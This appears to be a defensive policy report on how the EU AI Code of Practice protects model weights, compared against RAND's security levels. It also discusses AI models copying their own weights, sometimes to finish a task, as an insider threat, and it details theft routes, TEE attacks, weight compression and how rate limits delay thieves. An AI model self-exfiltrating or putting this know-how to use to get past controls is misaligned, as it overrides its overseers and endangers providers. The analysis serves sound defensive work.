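Companies have a reason to prefer a vague goal like Osmund's. If Larkfield reaches Tier 2 and loses its weights to a routine state operation, it will have missed a goal it set in writing. Osmund could suffer the same theft and claim that it never promised to stop such an attack. The AI Office can reduce this advantage by treating a vague goal as a breach of Measure 6.1, without waiting for a theft.

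## How does the Code compare with the RAND security levels?

The Code's description of an outside attacker comes almost word for word from an American report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND. The report examines how AI companies could protect the weights of their most advanced models from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the intelligence services of major powers. It includes a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

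Earlier drafts of the Code required SL3 by name. The final text names no level and mentions the RAND report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security against. The attackers in the Code's minimum Security Goal are still roughly those that SL3 is meant to stop, but Appendix 4 leaves out many of the measures RAND lists for that level.

### How RAND built the scale

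Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: 12 information security specialists from government and industry, 14 senior employees of leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They also drew on academic research, official guidance, and commercial and press reports of real attacks.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacking operation by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also lists 38 routes to a model's weights, many of which involve no hacking. An attacker might exploit a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about (a zero-day), find a poorly protected copy, tamper with a supplier's product, bribe an employee, pick up stray electromagnetic signals from a computer, or seize a data centre by force. Most of the 38 routes have worked against real targets.

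The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, so the attacker may still have other defences to defeat.

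Nevo and colleagues used these scores to help decide which defences belong at which level, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. A defence against a particular route generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1, so defences against bribery start at SL3. Nine routes, including armed break-ins and getting a spy hired, score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, although the number given in the report's text is eight.

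A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker:

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources and access | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | SL2 |
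| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
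| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

The budgets are a poor measure of the difference between criminals and states. OC4's budget is about $8,300 per person per month, half of OC3's if an OC3 operation lasts six months. But an intelligence service has usually already paid for tools it can reuse, so each new operation costs it relatively little.

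RAND is also more cautious about the highest level, SL5, than about SL3. It defines SL3 as security that can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, and SL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

For each level, Nevo and colleagues provide a benchmark, a list of the measures they think a system would need at a minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

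### The Code's attackers and OC3

The wording of the two definitions of an outside attacker is very close:

| Element | OC3 | Non-state external threat in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any operation of this capacity | "non-state actors" |
| Strength | "roughly less capable than or comparable to" | "roughly comparable to" |
| People | "ten individuals who are experienced professionals in information security" | "ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" |
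| Time | "several months" | "several months" |
| Budget | "up to $1 million" | "up to EUR 1 million" |
| Infrastructure | "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure" | "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" |
| Access | "no preexisting access to the organization" | "no pre-existing access to the target organisation" |

The change from dollars to euros raised the budget to about $1.17 million at the July 2025 exchange rate, but this hardly matters because the definition gives only a rough figure. The only substantive change is that the Code limits the definition to non-state actors. RAND classifies operations by their capacity, so a state operation with ten people and $1 million could count as OC3 but would fall outside the Code's definition. In practice, security that stops a criminal gang should also stop a state team with the same resources.

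RAND includes insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar level of investment to defending against other OC3 attackers. The Code defines insiders separately but takes several of its examples from RAND. It adds accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights, a threat absent from RAND's 38 attack routes. The Code also covers industrial spies who have already infiltrated the company, while RAND's experts gave an OC3 attacker at most a 20% chance of getting a spy hired.

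The Code's minimum Security Goal covers both kinds of attacker, so a signatory that meets it would be at or near SL3 under RAND's definition, although the Code doesn't use that term.

### Appendix 4 and the SL3 benchmark

The SL3 benchmark in RAND's report adds 40 measures to those for SL1 and SL2. Appendix 4 includes 5 of them largely intact and 18 in a weaker or vaguer form, and it has no specific counterpart for the other 17. Some of these classifications are debatable, but not enough to change the overall pattern. The table groups related measures together.

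| SL3 measures | Appendix 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Devices must identify themselves before joining the network (802.1x) | Same | Carried over |
| Searches of the premises for intruders and for unauthorised devices | Regular inspections for both | Carried over |
| Automated detection of unusual activity | Detection tools on all networks and devices | Carried over |
| Insider-threat programme | Background checks, training and integrity tests | Carried over |
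| Weights kept in a few centrally managed places | Register of all copies, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Weaker |
| Data centres guarded or locked at all times | Entry only for people who need it | Weaker |
| Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult | Hardened interfaces, and a limit on how many people can bypass them | Weaker |
| Code with access to the weights is simple and minimal | Security review of that code | Weaker |
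| Strict controls on sensitive access, such as approval by several people | Authorisation of each person and program, with a check every six months | Weaker |
| Manual monitoring of sensitive interactions | Security team that monitors alerts | Weaker |
| Limit on the number of queries per account | Limits on output rate, as one possible method | Weaker |
| Very frequent software updates; "Advanced" zero trust architecture | "Regular" updates; zero trust architecture of no stated standard | Weaker |
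| Enforcement of security policy on devices that use the network | General access management | Weaker |
| Security training for staff and a programme for reporting risks | Training on insider threats and how to report them | Weaker |
| Ongoing attempts to break in, including to buildings, and tests by an elite outside team | Frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate" | Weaker |
| Larger security team with experience of advanced attackers and of leading organisations | Security team, with no stated size or experience | Weaker |
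| Separate machines and cloud networks for weights | None | Missing |
| Detection of adversarial inputs, blocking of malicious queries, and no use of the model that bypasses monitoring | None | Missing |
| Frequent checks for hidden intrusions and altered systems | None | Missing |
| Compliance with two US security standards, NIST SP 800-171 and, in future, CMMC Level 3 | None | Missing |
| Careful sourcing of hardware, an inventory of software, and supplier security that matches the company's own | None | Missing |
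| Security rules enforced by software, staff awareness of monitoring, and a risk register | None | Missing |
| Decoy systems that reveal intruders | None | Missing |
| Two independent layers of security | None | Missing |

The interface rule is probably the most important one that the Code weakens. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Appendix 4 requires providers to limit the number of people with unhardened access but sets no maximum, so a provider could give 50 people such access and argue that it complies. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

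Other requirements in the Code are weaker than RAND's because they are less precise. Appendix 4 calls for zero trust architecture, in which the network does not trust a user or device merely because it is already inside. RAND measures this on a four-stage US government scale, accepting the lowest stage at SL1 and requiring the third at SL3, but Appendix 4 specifies no stage. RAND's SL2 benchmark also suggests installing security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems. Appendix 4 calls only for "regular" updates, which a provider could take to mean once a month.

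The most serious omission is supplier security. Appendix 4 has no measure aimed at attacks through the services and equipment a company buys, or through outside code it builds into its own software. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of success through each of these routes, assuming the target has only basic security. Other parts of Appendix 4, such as intrusion detection, may stop a later stage of the attack.

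The Code attaches "as appropriate" to encryption, confidential computing, external security reviews, simulated attacks and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Of these, only simulated attacks correspond to measures that RAND introduces at SL3. Encryption of the strength the Code specifies, external reviews and bug bounties belong to SL2. RAND requires external reviews at that level, whereas the Code's objective applies only if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate. The qualifier therefore weakens some fairly ordinary practices, though it does not make them optional.

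Appendix 4 is more than a shortened version of SL3, because it includes two measures that RAND reserves for SL4. These are integrity testing of staff and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep the weights hidden from the rest of the machine while the model runs.

In some ways, the Code is closer to a separate list of eight priorities that Nevo and colleagues recommended to leading AI companies:

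- a security plan that focuses on theft of the weights and unauthorised access to them;
- storage of all copies on a limited number of monitored systems;
- fewer people with access to the weights;
- hardened interfaces;
- insider-threat programmes;
- several layers of defence, in case one fails;
- simulated attacks by outside specialists who imitate real attackers; and
- confidential computing.

In 2024, no item on this list was fully in place across the leading companies, although RAND thought the companies could achieve most of the items within about a year. The Code contains some version of every item except the layers of defence. This overlap would explain why the Code includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure, but omits much of SL3.

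A signatory may still have to take the measures that Appendix 4 omits, because the appendix is only a minimum. If a provider cannot stop a ten-person gang without checking its suppliers, it has to check them. The AI Office can use RAND's list to decide what to ask. But the Code does not require signatories to go through the SL3 measures one by one, so a provider could describe its alignment with RAND's guidance in general terms and leave the Office to find the gaps.

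### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, the attackers may have a large stock of zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. RAND therefore no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, and specialised devices handle every external connection to those systems. The storage is isolated and protected against eavesdropping, and nobody may bring personal devices near it. Four independent layers of security protect the weights, instead of two. The company also vets its investors and regularly tries to steal its own weights.

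These measures would make research slower and less convenient, and some may require changes to how data centres are built. Appendix 4 mentions output rate limits only as one way to harden an interface and does not require hardware enforcement.

SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody has unsupervised access to them. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The company must develop its software and hardware itself or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, and must provide personal protection for executives and for employees who handle sensitive material.

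Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The main difficulty is that customers expect to use a model over the internet, and nobody knew how to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Developing and installing the necessary defences might take about five years, which would mean 2029 if work had begun at once. They recommended an early start on three projects:

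- physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world;
- hardware that lets people run a model but never exposes its weights; and
- completely isolated networks for training and research.

They also expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to put all of SL5 in place.

### How far to trust the levels

The RAND scale is based on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and the published scores are rough summaries of their opinions. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly stricter security and others slightly looser. The SL3 benchmark is more reliable than those for SL4 and SL5, because the experts disagreed much more about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system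 could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The scores also refer to a single operation. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of stealing a model's weights. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A system that would probably stop any one OC3 group could still lose its weights if enough groups tried.

There is also no certification for the RAND levels. Nevo and colleagues write that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard" and describe the benchmarks as information for security teams. A company can therefore announce that it has reached SL3 based on its own assessment. The company might mean that it has implemented the whole benchmark, or only that it believes it could stop an OC3 attacker.

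Implementing every SL3 measure does not prove that a system is at SL3. A company could implement all 40 and still overlook a copy of the weights on an old test server, which a thief could then steal. Conversely, a company that lacks one of the measures, such as decoy systems, might still stop every criminal gang that attacks it. RAND intended the benchmarks to help identify security that consistently falls short of what experts expect.

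Another limitation is that the scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and AI may since have changed how many people an attack requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) says that cyber operations have rarely had broad strategic effects partly because it is difficult to assemble enough experts. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

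### Successors to the 2024 report

Most of the new work concerns SL5, apart from RAND's five levels for algorithmic insights. Nevo has proposed a US national effort to reach SL5, and a separate group has begun writing a standard for it.

That group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, described a team of about 40 people who wanted to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. The technical work now involves about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

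The SL5 Task Force published its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and updated it on 4 June. It contains 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because companies must plan these years in advance, whereas they can install new software in weeks.

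The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* keeps weights in enclaves that must each fit within a single facility. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's boundary should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Network links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

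The standard covers more than the 2024 report did. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* includes research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, as well as the model's inputs and outputs. Like the Code, it treats a model that tries to copy itself as an insider threat.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists several unsettled issues, including whether AI chips with the required security features will be available in time and how to train a model across several sites if large data transfers must use physical media. The group also hasn't decided whether commercial encryption devices are good enough or companies need equipment that the US National Security Agency has approved for classified information.

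The Code does not require the SL5 standard, but a signatory could cite it in a Model Report as relevant guidance. The standard would be most useful to a provider whose Security Goal includes defending against top-priority state operations. RAND's SL3 benchmark from 2024 is still the closest match for the gangs and insiders that every signatory must plan for. Neither the SL5 standard nor the report on insights revises that benchmark.

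## Which technical measures protect the weights?

Model weights are hard to protect because the provider has to run the model, often on thousands of machines at once, and while it runs the weights sit in those machines' memory in readable form. The first three parts of Appendix 4 are meant to protect the weights under these conditions. They cover the company's network as a whole, the files and machines that hold the weights, and the software through which people and programs reach them.

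### General network security

Part 4.1 lists measures that any well-run company should have. To keep intruders off the network, signatories use strong passwords, multi-factor authentication (proof of identity besides the password) and 802.1X, a protocol that makes each device identify itself before it can connect. Wireless networks must be as secure as wired ones, and visitors get a separate network. These measures stop a thief who has bought a stolen password or who plugs a laptop into a network socket in a meeting room. They do less against a thief who takes over an employee's computer after the employee has logged in.

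The Code does not specify which kind of multi-factor authentication to use, though some kinds are much easier to defeat than others. A criminal can set up a fake login page that asks for both an employee's password and the six-digit code from their phone. A hardware security key defeats this attack because it checks the site's address before it responds. RAND accepts text messages and authentication apps at SL1, but requires hardware keys for access to weights from SL2 upward.

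The other three objectives in this part have one default measure each, and the measure always covers less than the objective:

- To reduce social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker, signatories filter email. A filter catches many fraudulent messages but not a phone call from someone who pretends to work in IT.
- To reduce the risk from malware and portable devices, they adopt a policy on removable media. This stops careless employees from plugging in a USB stick they found, but a thief on the payroll will ignore it.
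- To reduce the risk from software flaws, they install updates regularly. Updates close known flaws, which criminals often exploit for months, but do nothing about flaws that the vendor has not found.

### Weights in storage

Part 4.2 starts with a register of every device and location that stores weights. The register supports the other measures, because a security team cannot encrypt, guard or delete a copy it has forgotten. Copies accumulate quickly during training. For example, a provider that saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint every four hours during a three-month run would produce about 540 checkpoints, or more than 1,000 terabytes of files. It would delete most of them during the run, so software has to keep the register up to date.

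A register also lists only the copies that a person or system has recorded. An engineer who copies a checkpoint to a test server to track down a bug may not think to record the copy. At SL2, RAND expects companies either to block such copies technically or to search the network for them regularly. The Code's default measure does not include a search. A thief who obtained the register could also use it to locate every recorded copy, which is presumably why the Code calls for a "secure" register.

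The second objective is to prevent unauthorised copying to "unmanaged devices". The Code does not define the term, but in ordinary usage a managed device is one that the company administers and monitors, while an employee's personal laptop is unmanaged. Signatories must control access on every device that stores weights and set up alerts for when someone copies weights to an unmanaged one. Prevention depends on the access controls, because an alert comes only once copying has begun. Copying 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, which is common in data centres, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop it. An automatic block would work better, and a provider could adopt one as a substitute for the alert. Neither an alert nor a block would detect copying to a managed machine that the thief already controls.

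Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. It scrambles a file using a key, a long secret number, and only someone with the key can restore the file. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody can find it by trying them all. A thief who steals a disk or taps the cable between two data centres cannot read the weights without the key.

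Stealing the key is therefore much easier than breaking the encryption. The default measure keeps keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside the computer. A TPM can withhold a key unless the machine has started with the expected software, and the key stays behind if someone moves the disk to another machine. This suits a single server, but a provider with thousands of servers will probably also want a central key management system, which RAND requires at SL2.

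The Code requires signatories to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", which awkwardly combines an absolute rule with an exception. "As appropriate" is probably best read as giving some freedom over the method. A provider that left a stored copy unencrypted would struggle to justify it, since encrypting a file takes almost no effort.

Encryption has one large gap, because an intruder who takes over a server with permission to decrypt the weights can use it to decrypt them.

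The fourth objective allows Signatories to decrypt weights only for "legitimate use" and only into non-persistent memory, meaning working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This keeps readable copies from accumulating on disk as temporary files that a later intruder could find. To comply, a provider has to switch off some ordinary features, such as crash reports that save the contents of memory to disk. However, the memory may keep its contents for a while without power, and RAND describes attacks that freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen and then read what is left on them. An intruder with administrator rights can simply read the memory while the machine is running.

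The last objective in this part is physical access control. Only people who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the signatory must regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. These controls make it hard to walk out with a disk or attach a recording device to a server, but they do not stop a technician who has a valid reason to be in the room. The Code addresses that risk mainly through background checks. RAND's SL3 is more specific than the Code about inspections, with guards looking for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. It also requires at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route to the machines.

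### Confidential computing

The fifth objective in part 4.2 is to prevent unauthorised access to weights while the model is running. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. In a rented data centre, the people with that control may include the cloud company's administrators and anyone who hacks their accounts.

Confidential computing removes this access by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at that memory sees only scrambled data.

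The provider also needs a way to check that a distant machine really has a TEE, since a dishonest administrator could simply claim that it does. Remote attestation provides this check. A typical sequence is:

1. The provider encrypts the weights, sends them to the rented machine, and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.
2. The rented machine starts a TEE, and its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software inside.
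3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip can have.
4. The provider's key server verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the decryption key directly into the TEE, which decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Attestation shows which program is running, not whether that program is safe. If the approved software has a debugging function that prints the weights, the TEE will run it. RAND, which introduces confidential computing at SL4, therefore requires that the TEE run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response, and that it resist physical attacks. The key must also originate inside the TEE and stay there, which is stricter than the sequence above. The Code requires only that TEEs be "hardware-based,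 and attested".

#### Support in AI chips

Large models run mostly on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once, so a TEE that covered only the server's main processor would leave the weights exposed. In mid-2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but the technology for accelerators was not ready for production use.

The hardware has improved since then. Nvidia's H100 accelerator and its successor, the B200, support confidential computing when paired with a suitable main processor, and cloud companies rent out such machines. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's design, a protected virtual machine on the main processor holds the code and data and controls the accelerator, and the traffic between them is encrypted. Without encryption, an eavesdropper on this connection could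 reconstruct a model, as earlier research had shown. The drawback is that the virtual machine has full control over the accelerator, so an attacker who takes it over is inside the protected area.

Large models are also harder to protect because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. These chips constantly exchange data while the model runs, so the links between them need encryption too.

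For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security. The obstacles the paper describes are now largely practical. Companies have to manage keys across very large numbers of machines, and chip makers have no common format for attestation. Security staff may also struggle to investigate an incident inside an environment they cannot access. Most current projects cover only inference (running a finished model). Training has had less attention, although a late checkpoint is worth about as much to a thief as the final weights.

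#### Cost in performance

Confidential computing slows a model somewhat because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt data as it moves between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports that the H100 processed 4–8% less text in a given time. The loss shrank when the machine handled more requests at once or longer inputs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a performance loss on the B200 of only about 1–3% with a well-configured system, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai and so have an interest in a low figure, though they also published the high one. A service that needs 1,000 servers would need about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss, and about 667 more to make up for a 40% loss.

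The slowdown from confidential mode also depends on how a provider uses its machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which switching between models took longer in confidential mode. This would mostly affect providers that rotate many models through the same chips, since a provider that runs one large model continuously rarely needs to switch.

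These measurements affect what the Code requires, because signatories need to use confidential computing only "as appropriate". A provider that serves its model on H100s or B200s would struggle to argue that a loss of a few per cent makes confidential computing inappropriate, but the case for not using it is much stronger if a provider's training chips have no TEE, at least until it replaces them.

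#### Published weaknesses

Researchers have broken several TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit a shortcut in how current processors encrypt memory, and fixing it requires changing the processor itself. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers more protection than an ordinary office.

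This is less reassuring for a provider that rents its machines. Confidential computing should keep out the cloud company's staff, but some of them are allowed to open the servers. The provider then has to trust the cloud company's guards and staff checks, even though it hoped to avoid relying on that kind of trust.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone could extract a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The chip's attestation depends on this secret, so an attacker who had it could forge the signature in step 3. The provider's key server might then send the key to an unprotected machine. A provider can reduce this risk by refusing attestations from chip models with known flaws, but this does not protect against flaws that nobody has published.

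Confidential computing is still worth having, since most of the thieves covered by the Code's minimum Security Goal would find these attacks difficult. But a provider should not drop other measures just because it has a TEE.

### Interfaces to the weights

Very few people need the weights themselves. Customers need the model's answers, and most researchers need to run experiments on the model or train it further. Part 4.3 therefore requires signatories to harden the interfaces to the weights (the software between the weights and their users) so that people can use a model without being able to copy it.

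The first objective is to prevent unnecessary access. Signatories explicitly authorise each person and program that needs to reach the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review these permissions at least every six months. The review catches former employees whose accounts still work and programs that nobody uses any more. But someone who changes teams the day after a review could keep their old access for another six months. RAND's SL3 benchmark avoids this by making permissions expire unless someone renews them.

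The second objective concerns flaws in the interface software. A security team must review the software thoroughly, or automated tools must review it to the standard the provider uses for its other sensitive code. The Code joins these options with "and/or", so automated review alone is enough. This is a weak point, because an interface can work as its programmers intended and still leak the model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request. The function looks harmless, but a user who calls it for every weight gets the whole model. An automated tool that looks for programming errors might well miss this, since the code contains no error.

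For the third objective, reducing the risk of exfiltration, the Code says only that signatories must harden their interfaces "using methods such as output rate limiting". RAND is more specific and describes three kinds of interface that would be acceptable at SL3:

- Approved software that performs only a few fixed operations. For customers, this means that text goes in and text comes out. Trusted researchers can have a somewhat broader version that also supports further training.
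- A secure server on which researchers can run any code they like, with a strict limit on how much data can leave it.
- A room with an isolated network, where researchers can work freely with the weights but cannot bring storage devices in or out.

Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, give their users full access to the weights, so they fit none of these descriptions. A provider can rebuild the tools, which takes time, or let researchers keep unhardened access, which leaves a gap in the protection of the weights. Delays to interpretability research matter because it is partly safety research.

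The fourth objective limits that gap by restricting the number of people with unhardened access. A smaller group is safer because an outside attacker needs to compromise only one member. If each account has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of 50 accounts is compromised is about 40%, compared with just under 10% for ten accounts. The Code sets no maximum. At SL3, RAND suggests limiting access to 100 people for servers with limited output, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for making copies of the weights.

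### How long a rate limit delays a thief

Output rate limiting caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It relies on a model's answers being much smaller than its weights.

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the system can send out at most 100 gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least 20 days of undetected transfer. If the thief first compresses the copy to a quarter of its size, or 500 gigabytes, the minimum falls to five days.

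Thieves could realistically compress the weights to a quarter of their size, because a model that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 still works fairly well. RAND therefore advises companies to assume 4-bit weights when they set a limit. To allow for other savings, it suggests treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on fairly small models that thieves could make copies 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, cutting the transfer from months to days.

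The table shows how long different limits would delay theft of the 2-terabyte model. The last row uses RAND's suggestion to release less than 1% of the model's size per year from servers on which researchers run their own code.

| Limit on output | Full copy (2 TB) | Quarter size (500 GB) | One-hundredth size (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 5 days | About 5 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 2 days |
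| 20 GB a year (1%) | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |

A limit only slows the theft, so its value depends on whether anyone notices before the thief finishes. If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing each day, a thief who needs 20 days has a 36% chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs five days has a 77% chance.

Strict limits on outgoing data suit research servers better than public services. If ten million customers each receive 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the model sends out 300 gigabytes of text daily. A limit of 100 gigabytes would cut most of them off. The provider has to raise the limit as the service grows, but the weights stay the same size, so they could be copied out in less time. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate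 use.

The provider can partly resolve this conflict by setting a separate limit for each route out of the system. The route that carries customers' answers can have a high limit, since software can check that everything on it looks like an answer, and all other routes can have very low limits. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as ordinary text, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

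The provider also needs to limit the total amount of data that all users can remove, because individual allowances add up. RAND suggests that perhaps 50 approved researchers could each have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 40 years to remove a quarter-size copy of the 2-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months.

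An intruder with enough control over the system may be able to raise a limit on network traffic that exists only in software. The hardware limits that RAND introduces at SL4 avoid this problem, but neither kind of limit stops a thief from carrying out a disk.

### From the training cluster to a rented data centre

Most of these measures apply at particular stages of a model's life, and different people must carry them out. Suppose Larkfield, the invented provider with the two security tiers, trains a 2-terabyte model on its own cluster and later rents machines from a cloud company to serve its customers.

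| Stage | State of the weights | Main measures | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Readable in the memory of thousands of accelerators | Authorised access only, controlled entry to the building, confidential computing if the chips support it | Larkfield |
| Storage | Encrypted on Larkfield's servers | Register of copies, keys on TPMs, alerts on copying | Larkfield |
| Transfer | Encrypted on the network | 256-bit encryption, new entry in the register | Larkfield |
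| Loading | Encrypted on rented disks, then readable inside a TEE | Attestation, decryption only to working memory | The cloud company supplies the hardware; Larkfield checks the attestation and releases the key |
| Serving customers | Readable inside the TEE | Hardened interface, output limits, six-monthly access checks | Larkfield |
| Serving customers | As above | Guards, entry controls, inspections | The cloud company |

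The weights are probably most exposed during training. They spend months in readable form on a large number of machines, many engineers have reasons to work with them, and confidential computing is less mature for training than for other uses. Larkfield at least controls the building and employs the people. If it trained on rented machines, the weights would be just as exposed, and it would have less control.

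The transfer is brief and easy to protect, but it creates a second full copy in someone else's building. The Code requires Larkfield to encrypt this copy and enter it in the register. At SL3, RAND also requires several people to approve each new full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The Code has no such rule, so a single authorised engineer could make the transfer.

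Once the weights are on the cloud company's machines, that company does some of the work of protecting them, but Larkfield remains responsible under the Code. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the European Commission's list of signatories. However, Samwald and colleagues wrote Commitment 6 to cover signatories' own models and infrastructure. A cloud company that signs the Code therefore promises to protect its own models, but does not take over a customer's duty to protect a model that runs on its machines.

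Larkfield must therefore get the missing protections by contract. It needs to know who can enter the rooms with its machines, how often someone inspects them, and how quickly the cloud company will report a break-in. Large cloud companies rarely let customers inspect their buildings, so Larkfield may have to rely on an independent auditor's report. If the contract does not provide enough protection, Larkfield has to either find an alternative that achieves the same objective or rent elsewhere.

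Whether rented machines are shared also matters. RAND considers an ordinary cloud data centre secure enough for the physical requirements at SL2. At SL3, it requires machines not shared with any other organisation and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. Appendix 4 requires neither, so Larkfield could share a rented machine with strangers and rely on software, or preferably a TEE, to separate its work from theirs.

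When the rental ends, Larkfield has to make sure that no usable copy of the weights remains on the cloud company's disks, including in backups it may not know about. It cannot wipe those disks itself and may be unable to check that the cloud company has. But if the copies there were always encrypted and Larkfield kept the key on its own server, it can make them all unreadable by destroying that key. It should first make sure that its own copy uses a different key.

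## How does the Code deal with insiders, including the models themselves?

Even with encryption, access controls and hardened interfaces, some people and programs still have permission to use the weights. The Code calls the danger they pose "insider threats". Samwald and colleagues define these as accidental leaks and hostile operations by people or AI "with access to sensitive organisational resources". Such insiders include senior managers, infiltrators and models that copy their own weights (self-exfiltration).

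The definition of insiders covers more models than most of the chapter does. "Model" on its own normally means a systemic-risk model, but the Glossary defines "AI model" to include every other kind too. So a small coding assistant from another company counts as a possible insider if the provider's engineers have connected it to their systems.

A model might copy its weights to another server only because this helps it finish a task, which is neither "hostile" in the ordinary sense nor an accident. The provider could hardly use the lack of hostile intent as an excuse, because the definition lists self-exfiltration as an example without any condition about motive, and the Code's recital on interpretation favours readings that reduce systemic risk.

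### Insiders at AI and chip companies

The best-known criminal case at an AI company involved data-centre technology rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal cloud account, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

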